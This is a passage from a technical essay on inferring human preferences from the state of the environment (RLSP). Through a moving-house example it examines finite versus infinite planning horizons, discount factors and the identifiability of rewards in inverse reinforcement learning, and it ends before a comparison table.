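The analogy is weaker for Alice's goal, because people can compare clips of the packed boxes with clips of the new home, which gives the AI evidence about both. Take the Alice who gives boxes a weight of −1 and the new home 0.5, and suppose she will stay there for good and has a discount factor of 0.9. The home then has a value of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, and the boxes have a value of −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. An AI that mistakes these values for rewards overrates the boxes badly but still prefers the home. The home lasts, so the first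 of the two conditions doesn't hold, and the AI loads the van.

RLSP with a finite horizon gave the new home a weight of zero, so the robot had a reason to block the van even though the home would last. RLSP's error can therefore do serious harm in environments where confusing reward with value in clip comparisons would do none. The theorem about small errors has little bearing on this case, because the robot has no evidence about the end at all, which is different from slightly overrating the means.

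The amount of data also differs. Thousands of comparisons can bring an AI close to pure value, while from one room it inferred a weight of only 0.40 for the boxes. The error is therefore small at first, but a second preference in the robot's instructions may also be small, and then it matters which is larger.

Researchers who collect comparisons can also change the question by asking people to judge only what they see, although this did not fully work in the Atari experiments, or by choosing clips that end in the same state. But nobody can go back and ask Alice to pack as if nothing after the robot's arrival mattered, and the robot can't choose what she is halfway through when it arrives.

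To fix this error for clips, Marklund and Van Roy propose learning V as a separate function alongside r, but that needs far more evidence than one room contains. With only one observed state, a robot that could choose any value function could explain the boxes with any reward. It would instead have to calculate V from a candidate reward and the dynamics of the house. This assumes that Alice understands those dynamics, so if she is wrong about when the van is coming, the robot will again misread why she packed.

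## How would one compute with an Alice who goes on planning?

The equations for an Alice who goes on planning are older than RLSP. *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning* (Bloem and Bambos, 2014) extended the method that RLSP builds on to a person with no last step, and a 2018 paper with the same title by Zhou, Bloem and Bambos developed it further. Both papers' methods learn from demonstrations. No published paper appears to combine their equations with RLSP's sum over hidden pasts, so the combination below and its numerical examples do not come from any of these papers.

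### Values that ignore the clock

In the finite-horizon model, every time step has its own Q and V because a different number of steps remains. If Alice has no last step, the time subscripts disappear:

Q(s, a) = θ·f(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a)

Alice takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), whether the robot arrives in a minute or in a year. Any event that happens at a set time, such as the van's arrival, must therefore be represented in the state.

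V now depends on itself, and there is no final step to work backwards from. The algorithm starts with a guess, such as V = 0 everywhere, computes Q from it, computes a new V from Q, and repeats this until the values settle. Gleave and Toyer note that if γ is below 1, the procedure converges to the same values from any starting guess. Each repetition multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, 66 repetitions are enough to reduce the error to a thousandth of the original, and at γ = 0.99, 688 are enough.

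With an infinite horizon, Alice's choices in the apple harvest no longer depend on how soon deployment is. The finite-horizon Alice picked an apple with probability 92%, 81% and then 50% as deployment approached. If γ = 0.9, the tree never runs out and the basket keeps its apples, the infinite-horizon Alice picks one with probability 99.98% at every step. The probability is higher because an apple in the basket now gives her two units of reward per step forever, which adds up to 20 after discounting.

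Without a discount, the values would usually be infinite. An Alice who gets 0.5 units per step in one home and 0.6 in another would expect an infinite total from either, so the model couldn't rank the two homes by her preference. The softened maximum makes the values infinite even when all the weights are zero, because a choice among n actions adds ln n to the value at every step. With a discount, no value can exceed (r_max + ln n)/(1 − γ), where r_max is the highest reward of any state.

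Even then, the ln n term needs some care. Suppose Alice always has five possible actions in one house and four in another. At γ = 0.99, the model assigns the first house a value 22 units higher, although she has no preference between them. Over ten undiscounted steps, the difference would be only about two units. The designer can avoid this by giving every state the same number of actions, adding ones that do nothing where necessary.

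### The gradient

RLSP's gradient depends on how V changes with the weights. Differentiating the equation for V gives

F(s) = f(s) + γ Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) F(s′)

or, written for all states at once, F = f + γP_πF. Here P_π is the transition matrix under Alice's policy, which lists the probability of going from each state to each other state in one step. F(s) is the discounted total of each feature that Alice expects from state s onwards, including what she expects after deployment. The finite-horizon version started from F₀(s0) = f(s0), but this one has no starting condition. It is a system of linear equations with the solution F = (I − γP_π)⁻¹f, where I is the identity matrix.

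The contribution of a single action to the gradient becomes

g(s, a) = f(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) F(s′) − F(s).

This is the same comparison as in the finite-horizon version, but it now extends past the robot's arrival.

In the moving example, suppose Alice either packs at time −1 and lives in the new home from time 1 onward, or stays in the old home forever. The algorithm starts with both weights at zero, so its simulated Alice packs half the time. With γ = 0.9, a room full of boxes has an expected feature total of 1 for boxes and 9 for the new home. Seeing that she packed therefore adds 0.45 to the gradient for the box weight and 4.05 to the gradient for the home weight, compared with 0.5 and 0 in the finite-horizon version. With a standard normal prior on each weight, the infinite-horizon estimates settle at 0.04 for boxes and 0.37 for the new home.

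If RLSP models Alice as planning over an infinite horizon, it should apply the discount to her planning but use ordinary probabilities for her past actions. Gleave and Toyer show that the usual discounted method in the infinite-horizon literature instead maximises a "discounted likelihood", which multiplies the logarithm of each action's probability by γᵗ, with t counted from the start of the record, so the earliest actions count most. In a lookback window of 50 steps with γ = 0.9, Alice's last action before deployment would have about 0.6% of the weight of her first, although the last action may be the one that filled the room with boxes. The discounted likelihood is also not a proper probability distribution, so adding it up over possible pasts would not give the probability of the observed state.

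### What stays the same in the algorithm

Shah and colleagues compute their gradient in two passes. A backward pass finds Alice's policy and the expected features F. A forward pass then starts at time −T and keeps two quantities for each state, the probability pₜ(s) that Alice's house is in that state and the gradient Gₜ(s) of that probability:

pₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ pₜ(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

Gₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) [pₜ(s) g(s, a) + Gₜ(s)]

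The sums run over states s and actions a. The first p is the robot's belief distribution over the initial state, and the first G is zero. At time 0, the gradient of ln p(s0 | θ) is G₀(s0)/p₀(s0).

The forward pass is unchanged except that π and g are now the same at every step. The backward pass solves for V and F directly instead of taking T steps back from a final value of zero. T then affects only the forward pass, where it sets how far back the AI looks, and γ determines how far ahead Alice looks.

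*Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) points out that the probability of an endless series of actions is ill-defined, because it is a product of infinitely many numbers below one. Methods that learn from demonstrations avoid this problem by working with the policy instead of the whole series. RLSP does not face it, even if Alice plans over an infinite future, because it multiplies probabilities only over the T steps before deployment.

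Zhou and colleagues also show that their problem is convex, which means that an algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. RLSP lacks this guarantee, whether the horizon is finite or infinite, because it adds up the probabilities of many hidden pasts, and the logarithm of such a sum can have several peaks.

### The price of a fixed point

The extra computation is in the backward pass. With T = 10, finite-horizon RLSP needs ten sweeps to find the values for each new θ, while the infinite-horizon version needs hundreds at γ = 0.99. This hardly matters for a gridworld. With 10,000 states, five actions and one outcome per action, 688 sweeps take about 34 million small calculations, which an ordinary laptop can do quickly.

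Reusing old values saves much of this work. If an update changes the reward of every state by at most 0.001, then at γ = 0.99 no value changes by more than 0.1. The previous V is therefore a close first guess, whereas a guess of zero could be off by 100 or more. The sampling version of Shah and colleagues' algorithm already starts each calculation from the previous values.

The length of a step matters more. Suppose a step is one minute and Alice gives a reward a day away half the weight of an immediate one. Then γ is about 0.9995, and reducing the error to a thousandth takes over 14,000 sweeps. A robot that models a house move minute by minute would need a faster solver or a coarser description of Alice's plans.

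Economists have long had the same difficulty. One of their standard methods, the nested fixed point algorithm, solves for the values again at every update of the preferences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* shows that this algorithm and maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning belong to the same class of optimisation problems. Newer methods try to avoid the repeated calculation. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion*, Wu, Ke and Wu (2023) solve the planning problem only partially before each change to the reward, and prove that this still converges under their assumptions. RLSP could probably use the same approach.

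*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification And A Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) goes further and replaces the repeated planning with standard prediction methods. But its method fits the reward to observed actions, and a robot that finds a room full of boxes has not seen Alice act. The robot would first have to reconstruct her actions, which requires the policy that the method was meant to avoid computing.

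Large environments need another change. Deep RLSP, the version by Lindner and colleagues, already uses a policy that does not depend on the time step, but it adds up features only until deployment. If there is no discount and each action has only one possible outcome, the correction is simple: the simulation that runs backwards from the observed room also has to run forwards from it for some number of steps, and the simulation that starts in the past has to continue to the same later date. In the moving example, the first simulation would then contain both the boxes and the new home. With a discount, the terms no longer cancel as neatly, and the algorithm would have to estimate F at every step of the past. Nobody appears to have tested either version.

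### Other ways to give Alice a future

The simplest alternative keeps the finite horizon but moves the end to H steps after deployment. Alice's countdown then happens after the robot arrives, so it distorts the observed state much less. The method works well if H covers all of her current plans. If H covers only a week and the move is a fortnight away, the new home again cannot explain the boxes. With a discount, this alternative is the same calculation as before, because starting from V = 0 and stopping after H sweeps gives exactly the values for an Alice with H steps left.

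The designer can keep the horizon ending at deployment but replace V₁(s) = 0 with a terminal value, which reflects how well each state prepares Alice for what comes next. If that value is the fixed point V, and the gradient likewise starts from F rather than zero, a discounted backward pass returns V and F at every earlier step. The result is identical to the infinite-horizon version, so existing finite-horizon code needs only a discount and different starting values.

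A terminal value that doesn't change with θ corrects only part of the error. If a designer knows about the move and gives the packed room a continuation value of 4.5, the true figure in the earlier example, the false preference for boxes nearly vanishes because that value now explains the packing. But the weight on the new home stays at zero, because changing it has no effect on the model's predictions. The robot therefore has little reason to block the van, but it still has no reason to help load it.

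The designer can't let the robot fit the values freely either. A lemma in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets the final value to zero and lets the reward depend on the time and the action. Then, for any policy that gives every action some probability and any choice of the other values, exactly one reward function produces both that policy and those values. Choosing the values therefore determines the reward, so the robot has to derive the values from θ.

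The table shows what the robot learns from the packed room under each model, using the same prior as before.

| Model of Alice | Weight on boxes | Weight on the new home |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at deployment | 0.40 | 0 |
| Stops at deployment, with a fixed terminal value of 4.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Stops 9 steps after deployment | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Stops 100 steps after deployment | under 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Never stops, γ = 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
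| Never stops, average reward | no finite answer | no finite answer |

The weight on the new home falls from 0.35 to 0.07 as the horizon grows from 9 to 100 steps, because even a slight preference adds up to enough over a hundred steps to explain the packing. When the robot adds the inferred reward to the reward from its instructions, a λ that the designers tuned for one horizon may therefore be far too small or too large for another. The same is true of a λ tuned for one value of γ, which the robot doesn't know.

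The average-reward model avoids the choice of γ. Alice maximises her average reward per step over the long run, and the first equation becomes

Q(s, a) = θ·f(s) − ρ + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where ρ is that average, including the contribution of the softened maximum. Subtracting it at every step keeps the total from growing forever. V then measures how much better or worse off Alice is for starting in a particular state, and only differences in V have a meaning. Wu and colleagues chose this model because earlier methods assumed that the person's discount factor was known. In their tests on simulated robots, it generally did better than existing methods.

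Wu and colleagues assume that, under any given policy, the long-run pattern of states is the same whatever the starting state. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption for large populations in which each person responds to the others' average behavior. A vase that can't be mended violates Wu and colleagues' assumption, because once broken it stays broken. So does a move from which Alice never returns, which is why the table has no numbers for this model. The assumption fits things that come and go, such as dust, groceries and laundry.

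Without a discount, the sweeps are also no longer guaranteed to shrink the error. Alkır and colleagues solve this by assuming that every action in every state has some chance of leading to a shared set of next states. They subtract this common part from the transition probabilities, and the remainder sums to less than one, so it acts as a discount. In their examples, the spread of malware and consumer choice, the method closely reproduced the original behaviour. However, they assume that the long-run averages of the features are known, while the robot has only a single observation of one house.

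*Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) also makes the reward more flexible. It uses an infinite horizon and learns rewards that are not weighted sums of a fixed list of features. This flexibility helps with many demonstrations, but with one room it would bring back the useless explanation that Alice wants exactly this arrangement and nothing else.

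### A robot that could arrive on any day

All of these models still assume that Alice had been acting for exactly T steps when the robot arrived. One can treat the arrival time as random instead. Suppose that after each step, the robot stays away for another step with probability δ and otherwise arrives. The lookback window then has length k with probability (1 − δ)δᵏ, which is a geometric distribution, and the probability of the observed state becomes

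d(s0) = (1 − δ) Σ δᵏ Pr(Alice's house is in state s0 after k steps)

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The same formula, with γ in place of δ, appears in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) as a measure of how often a person visits each state when later visits count less. It also simplifies the forward pass, because d satisfies

d(s′) = (1 − δ) p(start = s′) + δ Σ d(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

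The robot can solve this as one system of linear equations, and a second system of the same form gives the gradient. A random window may also make RLSP less sensitive to a wrong T. In the battery world, a window of 100 steps implied that Alice waited until the 98th step to insert the battery. A geometric window would still give some probability to the short pasts in which it makes sense for her to insert it then.

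If δ is very close to 1, Alice has probably lived in the house for a long time and the starting state hardly matters. The probability of each state then approaches the share of time the house spends in it over the long run. This suits boxes and groceries but not the vase. In the earlier example, a careful Alice goes round the vase with probability 0.98 each time she crosses the room. After a thousand crossings, the chance that it is still whole is less than one in ten million. In the long run, an intact vase is next to impossible for careful and careless people alike, so the robot can use the vase to tell which Alice is only if it assumes a window of limited length.

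A discount can also represent a constant chance that everything ends after the next step. An Alice who cares only about what happens before the robot arrives, but doesn't know when that will be, therefore plans exactly like an infinite-horizon Alice with γ = δ. She still packs, because the van may well come before the robot. The distortion in RLSP therefore arises because its Alice acts as if she knew the deployment date. A designer could remove it just by making the date random and hiding it from her. But γ and δ would then be the same number, so the model would again be unable to describe a new tenant with plans for twenty years.

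### Two weeks of boxes in ten years

Random arrival also allows a direct estimate of how worried the robot should be about boxes. Suppose that people move once every ten years and have packed boxes in the living room for two of those 520 weeks. Suppose also that one person in 10,000 likes living among boxes and always keeps them there. The robot arrives in a random week and finds boxes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it has met a box-lover is

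0.0001 × 1 / (0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 2/520) ≈ 0.025.

The boxes are 260 times as likely in a box-lover's home as in anyone else's, but box-lovers are so rare that about 97.5% of the packed rooms belong to people who are moving. A robot should therefore help load the van, though the 2.5% chance that the owner is a box-lover may justify asking before it throws the boxes away.

The robot needs the infinite-horizon model to arrive at the figure of 2 in 520. If it can simulate people who want a new home, it can predict that they will pack shortly before a move and live without boxes the rest of the time. It can't predict this with the finite-horizon model, because no one in that model has a reason to move after deployment.

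The result depends just as much on the prior. If one person in 1,000 were a box-lover, the probability would be 21%. The normal prior in the earlier examples makes liking boxes far more common, since half of all people have a positive box weight under it and 16% have a weight above 1. This is why the infinite-horizon calculation still gave boxes a weight of 0.04. Modeling Alice as having a future gives the robot a better explanation for the boxes, but the robot still needs knowledge about people to know that box-lovers are rare.

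The estimate also assumes that the robot's arrival is unrelated to the move. If people are ten times as likely to get a household robot in a week when they are packing, the chance that a packed room belongs to a box-lover drops to about 0.3%.

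## Can any observation tell means from ends?

The 2.5% estimate was based on only two kinds of people, those who love boxes and those who are moving. A robot that has to infer Alice's weights has many more explanations to choose from once it assumes she plans for the future. In the moving example, seeing the boxes raises a finite-horizon robot's probability that Alice likes boxes from 50% to 67% and leaves its probability that she likes the new home at 50%. A robot that assumes she keeps planning, with a discount factor of 0.9, gives only a 53% probability that she likes boxes but a 93% probability that she likes the new home.

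Suppose the new home differs from the old one in having a garden, a larger kitchen and a shorter commute, each with its own weight. Packing is evidence that Alice likes the combination, but the robot can be only 69% sure that she likes each individual feature. Correcting the horizon removes a false conclusion about boxes but leaves the robot unsure why Alice is moving. This uncertainty is justified, because one packed room is weak evidence about any single feature of the new home.

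### Rewards that cancel out

Some differences in what Alice wants would never show in her behaviour, however long the robot watched. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described a large family of them in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and add the following amount to the reward whenever Alice moves from state s to state s′:

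γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Alice gets a bonus when she enters a state with a high potential and loses it when she leaves. Over an infinite horizon, each bonus cancels with the loss at the next step, leaving only −Φ of the state where she started. She can't change where she started, so her best behavior stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping and rescaling are the only changes to the reward that leave the best behavior unchanged in every environment.

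Suppose Φ is 10 for a living room full of boxes and 0 for every other state, and γ is 0.9. Alice then gains 9 units when she packs and loses 10 one step later, when the boxes go. When she packs, that later loss is discounted to 9, so the gain and loss cancel. Alice therefore behaves exactly as she would if she neither loved packing nor hated to see the boxes leave.

If Alice's planning ends at deployment, the cancellation is incomplete. Over the T steps that lead to the observed state s0, the shaping terms add up to

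γᵀΦ(s0) − Φ(start)

and Alice can influence the first term. In the example, she collects the 9 units and never pays the 10. If she has one chance to pack and gives boxes a weight of −1, the finite-horizon model predicts that she packs with a probability of 29% without the shaping and more than 99.9% with it.

The leftover term appears where the finite-horizon model omits the continuation value W. If Φ equals W, a finite-horizon Alice with the shaped reward makes the same choices as an Alice with the original reward who plans beyond that horizon.

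### What remains open when the robot knows every choice

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full extent of the ambiguity for a Boltzmann-rational person with an infinite horizon. They assume that the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the exact probability of every action in every state, which is far more than any household robot could know. Now pick any value function v whatsoever. The reward

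r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

reproduces Alice's choices exactly, and v is then the value she places on each state. Every v gives a reward that fits, and no other rewards fit.

This is because there are more rewards to infer than facts to infer them from. A house with 10,000 states and five actions has 50,000 combinations of state and action, each with its own reward. Alice's behaviour gives only 40,000 independent facts, because the probabilities of the five actions in each state must add up to one. That leaves 10,000 numbers free, one value of v for each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) still gives this as the limit of what behaviour alone can reveal. Setting v to zero everywhere is permitted and describes a person who never looks ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods for inferring rewards tacitly assume such a person.

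RLSP's reward depends only on the state, which helps a great deal because it leaves only 10,000 rewards to find, one for each state. Cao and colleagues show when this restriction is enough for Alice's choices to determine the reward up to a constant. In the simplest case, where every action has one certain outcome, two states are linked if Alice can reach either one from the same state, depending on which action she takes. Her choices then determine the reward up to a constant exactly when a chain of these links connects all the states.

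The moving example fails this test. In the old home, Alice can pack or leave the room as it is, which links the packed and unpacked states. But once she has packed, the van takes her to the new home whatever she does, so she never chooses between the new home and anything else. If the robot saw a million such moves, it would learn only the probability that she packs, which depends on a weighted sum of θ_b and θ_n. If she could also unpack on the morning of the move and stay, the new home would be linked to the other two states. Her choices would then determine both weights, provided that the robot knew γ.

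A finite horizon can also identify the reward in theory. Cao and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently varied environment, at most one unchanging reward (up to a constant) fits how Alice's choices change as the end approaches. However, the observer must know how much she values the final state, which RLSP assumes is zero. If the assumed value is wrong, the theorem implies that either no reward fits or only a single wrong one does.

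### The unknown discount factor

The robot doesn't know γ, and the choices can't reveal it without further assumptions. What matters to Alice when she chooses is γV(s′), the discounted value of where she will end up. A robot that assumes a smaller factor γ′ can make up for it by scaling every value up by γ/γ′. It follows from Cao and colleagues' equation that the reward

r̂(s) = r(s) + (γ/γ′ − 1) V(s)

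then reproduces all her choices. This is the conflation of reward and value again, now with an infinite horizon and unlimited data. The more the robot underestimates how far ahead Alice looks, the more of her future it counts as present enjoyment.

Suppose Alice packs with a probability of 80% on any day in the old home. Once the boxes are packed, she moves with a probability of 98% and otherwise unpacks. She never leaves the new home, and she has two possible actions in every state. The table shows the rewards a robot would infer from these exact probabilities, relative to a day in the old home without boxes.

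| Assumed discount factor | Reward for a day with boxes | Reward for a day in the new home |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | −0.76 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 4.81 |

The predicted behaviour is the same in all three rows. Below a discount factor of about 0.6, the robot concludes that Alice likes boxes, and more data from the same house would never correct this mistake.

Economists found this gap earlier, in models of repeated choice. A result in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) implies that every discount factor fits data on these choices equally well unless the researcher adds restrictions. Most researchers fix the factor at a plausible value such as 0.95, according to *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018). They also often set the utility of one option to zero in every state. Choice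 data cannot refute that zero, but the zero can change what the model predicts under new circumstances, much like the zero that RLSP puts after deployment.

A short list of features could break the tie. If (γ/γ′ − 1)V(s) is not a weighted sum of those features, the wrong discount factor no longer fits. Abbring and Daljord report that Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) identified the discount factor this way, by assuming a particular form for the utility function. The result depends on that form being right. A robot whose list left out the garden might infer a wrong γ to compensate.

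Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for the usual models of behaviour, even a slightly wrong discount factor γ can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure this error on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how differently the true and inferred rewards rank possible ways of acting. In any environment where actions have an effect, no bound below 0.5 holds for the error, however close the wrong γ is to the right one.

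This is a worst case over every possible reward, including those with enormous shaping terms that cancel under one discount factor but not completely under another. Few people have preferences like that, so an AI with a sensible list of features may do much better. But in the packing-day example, a rare and very enjoyable trip was enough for a reward with about 6% of value mixed in to make the AI pack forever.

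*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the analysis to people who discount in other ways. One of these is bounded planning, in which Alice gives full weight to the next n steps and none to anything later. Unlike the horizon in RLSP, this limit moves forward with her. Even an AI with complete knowledge of her choices could not infer her reward precisely enough to work out the best behaviour for a planner with an ordinary discount factor below 1. The result holds in nearly every environment that eventually ends. It matters when a robot learns from a short-sighted person and then plans further ahead on her behalf.

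In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) found that algorithms often gave better results, and gave them faster, when they assumed a shorter horizon than the true one. They attribute this to the wider range of behaviour an algorithm can produce with a long horizon, which makes it more likely to fit accidental features of the data when data is limited. A single observed state is very little data, so a robot might do well to assume a somewhat shorter horizon for Alice than her true one. But the horizon still has to be long enough to include the new home, and a horizon that ends at deployment is too short.

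### A van that comes late

Evidence from a second situation can separate explanations that agree in the first. For example, two people with a discount factor of 0.9 might each have one chance to pack. One gives boxes a weight of −1 and the new home 0.5, while the other gives boxes 3.5 and doesn't care about the new home. If the van comes right after the robot arrives, both pack with a probability of 96%, and the robot could not tell them apart however many such moves it observed. If the van comes five steps later, anyone who packs has to live with the boxes in the meantime. The person who wants the new home then packs with a probability of 14%, while the one who likes boxes packs almost every time.

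A difference in patience has a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a punctual van, the first set of weights leads to packing 44% of the time and the second 85%. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if the observer knows how someone acts in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, at most one reward, up to a constant, fits both behaviors. In the second case, the observer must also know the discount factors.

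Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) drop that last requirement in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*. They study several people who want the same thing but look ahead by different, unknown amounts, as doctors in an intensive care unit might differ in how soon they take a patient off a ventilator. If the algorithm assumes the wrong discount factors, it finds either no reward that fits or only one, which may be wrong. With more than two people, however, only a small range of discount factors allowed any reward to fit in their tests, so they could often infer both the horizons and the reward from the data. This would be hard to apply in a home, where it is difficult to find three people who want the same things from the living room.

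The late van is an example of what economists call an exclusion restriction. It changes what Alice can expect later without changing what a room full of boxes is like today, so her response shows how much weight she gives to the future. Abbring and Daljord list studies that use this idea, including one on how buyers of game consoles respond to the expected quality of future releases and one on how students respond to the expected resale price of a textbook.

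Abbring and Daljord show that one such restriction usually narrows the discount factor to a finite set, which may contain more than one value, although the intuition behind these studies is that it reveals the factor. The restriction does give a single value when the decision is when to stop, and a permanent move is roughly such a decision. People who give extra weight to the present have two discount parameters instead of one, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) reports that at least two restrictions are needed to identify them.

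Restrictions of this kind matter most for predicting behaviour under conditions that have never occurred. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars had been so high for so long that past data could not show how people would respond to a lower one. Economists instead estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to calculate what owners would do under other tax rates. A household robot faces the same problem, because its arrival gives Alice options she never had before.

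### Looking again later

The simplest new evidence is a second look at the same room. Suppose the robot returns after a few weeks, when only 5% of people who had been packing for a move would still have boxes in the living room, while box-lovers always would. Finding the boxes still there is 20 times as likely if Alice loves boxes as if she was packing, so it raises the probability that she loves boxes from 2.5% to about 34%. Finding them at another such visit raises it to about 91%, if the robot treats the two visits as independent. If the boxes are gone at either visit, Alice is not a box-lover.

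The timing of the visits matters more than their number. If the robot looks again the next day, 13 out of 14 movers still have their boxes, and the probability barely rises, from 2.5% to 2.7%. Treating the visits as independent also overstates the final probability, since a move that has fallen behind schedule once is likely to be late again. If half of the movers who still had boxes at the first return visit also have them at the second, the final probability is 51% instead of 91%.

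An observer who visits repeatedly can only learn which things are lasting and which are temporary, and some means last for decades. A fire extinguisher is there at every visit, although nobody wants it for its own sake. Boxes can also stay because nobody has dealt with them. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has boxes that they never unpacked after an old move and don't like. These people are ten times as common as box-lovers, and their living rooms look the same as box-lovers' at every visit, so the probability that Alice loves boxes can never rise above about 9%.

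Abandoned plans leave similar traces. In an example from Skalse and Abate, joining a gym has a reward of −1, working out one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that is 30. The person divides any reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before joining, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person joins. Once it is time to work out, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so someone who did not foresee this change of mind goes home. A robot that found the membership card month after month would be wrong to infer either that the person likes cards or that they are about to exercise.

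### Watching, asking and knowing people

The robot could watch what Alice does on the morning of the move. If she can either load the van or keep the boxes in the living room for good, the two people from the late-van example choose differently more than 99.9% of the time. Observing this one choice would therefore show which of the two she is, although a whole history of packing could not. The robot only has to avoid interfering, because if it acts on its first inference and locks the door, Alice never makes the choice that would have corrected it. The robot's presence may also affect what it sees, since Alice might leave boxes where they are because she expects the robot to carry them.

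Asking Alice is quicker, but the question has to separate wanting the boxes from wanting what they lead to. A mover and a box-lover would both say yes to "Do you want these boxes here?" Marklund and Van Roy make the same point about chess, where a player who cares only about winning will usually prefer a sequence of moves that captures the opponent's queen. An AI that asked about queens would learn that the player wants to capture them. Asking "Would you want the boxes here if you weren't moving?" removes the move from the comparison, as a late or cancelled van would, but without inconveniencing Alice. If her answer is right 95% of the time, a yes raises the probability that she loves boxes from 2.5% to about 33%, nearly as much as a return visit some weeks later would. A no lowers it to about 0.1%.

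The question assumes that the robot has already thought of the move, which requires knowing something about how people live. Researchers have tried more abstract kinds of prior knowledge. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, describes a method that favors explanations in which a person's reward changes only a few times. An assumption like this can rule out a sudden preference for boxes that ends when the van arrives, but it can't rule out a lasting one.

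A general preference for simple explanations could make matters worse. Skalse and Abate recount that Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that an algorithm which learns a person's reward and way of choosing together, and favours the simplest combination, always has degenerate solutions. "Alice likes boxes" is simpler than an explanation involving a van, a new address and a date, but far less likely to be true.

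## What else must a model of ongoing human planning contain?

The robot's model of the house must also include the van, the new address and the date, because an infinite-horizon Alice chooses her actions based only on the current state, not the time step. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that research on inferring rewards typically assumes a policy of this kind. If the state records only which home Alice lives in and whether it is full of boxes, the evening before the move is identical to every other evening, and she has no more reason to pack on that evening than on any other.

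### A date and a lease

Suppose a robot knows that people move about once every ten years but keeps no date in its state. Its simulated Alice expects the van to come on any given day with a probability of 1 in 3,650. As before, she gives a day with boxes a weight of −1 and a day in the new home a weight of 0.5, and γ is 0.9. Packing now means living among boxes for years, which is worth about −9 units to her, so she packs with a probability of about 1 in 8,000. If she knew the van would come after a single day with boxes, she would pack with a probability of 96%.

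This robot needs another explanation for the boxes it finds. With the usual prior, the most probable weights are 0.36 for boxes and about 0.001 for the new home. The finite-horizon model gave 0.40 and 0, so switching to an infinite horizon barely changes the inference. Making Alice more patient doesn't help either. At γ = 0.9999 she thinks packing is worthwhile, but she packs straight away and then lives among boxes for ten years on average. Without a date in the state, no discount factor can make the modeled Alice live without boxes for years and then pack in the last two weeks.

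The remedy is to make the number of days until the van comes part of the state. Alice can then follow the same policy at all times and still pack when one day is left but not when sixty are left.

A signed lease belongs in the state for a different reason. It changes what Alice loses by staying. Suppose she has come to dislike the new home slightly and now gives it a weight of −0.2. If she could back out without penalty, she would pack with a probability of 7%. If breaking the lease carries a penalty of 10 units, the probability is over 99.9%. The boxes are then good evidence that she has signed something, but not that she still wants to go.

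The robot can't see the date or the lease in a pile of boxes, so it has to consider many possible dates or look for a letter or a calendar. People are good at picking up such hints. Lopez-Brau and colleagues describe an empty reception desk with a chewed pencil, a half-finished crossword and a mobile phone on it. Anyone who sees the phone can guess that the receptionist expects to be back soon. A model that ends at the moment of observation can't include the receptionist's return, so it could only treat the phone's place on the desk as something the receptionist wanted.

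### Small steps in a larger plan

Packing consists of smaller jobs, and Alice may not think of all of them in advance. She might fill three boxes before she notices that she has no tape. RLSP's Alice never overlooks a job in this way, because she works out the consequences of every action up to her horizon and makes mistakes only when choosing which action to take.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, build the limitation into the planning itself. Their simulated person searches for a route to a goal but stops after considering a randomly drawn number of possible states. The person then follows a partial plan to a promising state, one that is easy to reach and seems close to the goal, and plans again from there.

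That estimate of closeness serves as a continuation value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier models of short-sighted people, which, like RLSP, assign zero reward to everything beyond a fixed horizon. A person who plans only as far as finding the tape can still have a rough idea that tape brings the move closer. Alice's limited foresight therefore doesn't justify setting the value of her future to zero.

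Their algorithm infers a goal by keeping a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. As new observations arrive, it extends the plans, gives more weight to the guesses that fit and discards the rest. They tested it on four tasks against a standard method that treats people as Boltzmann-rational. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the person's actions, and its average computing time per step.

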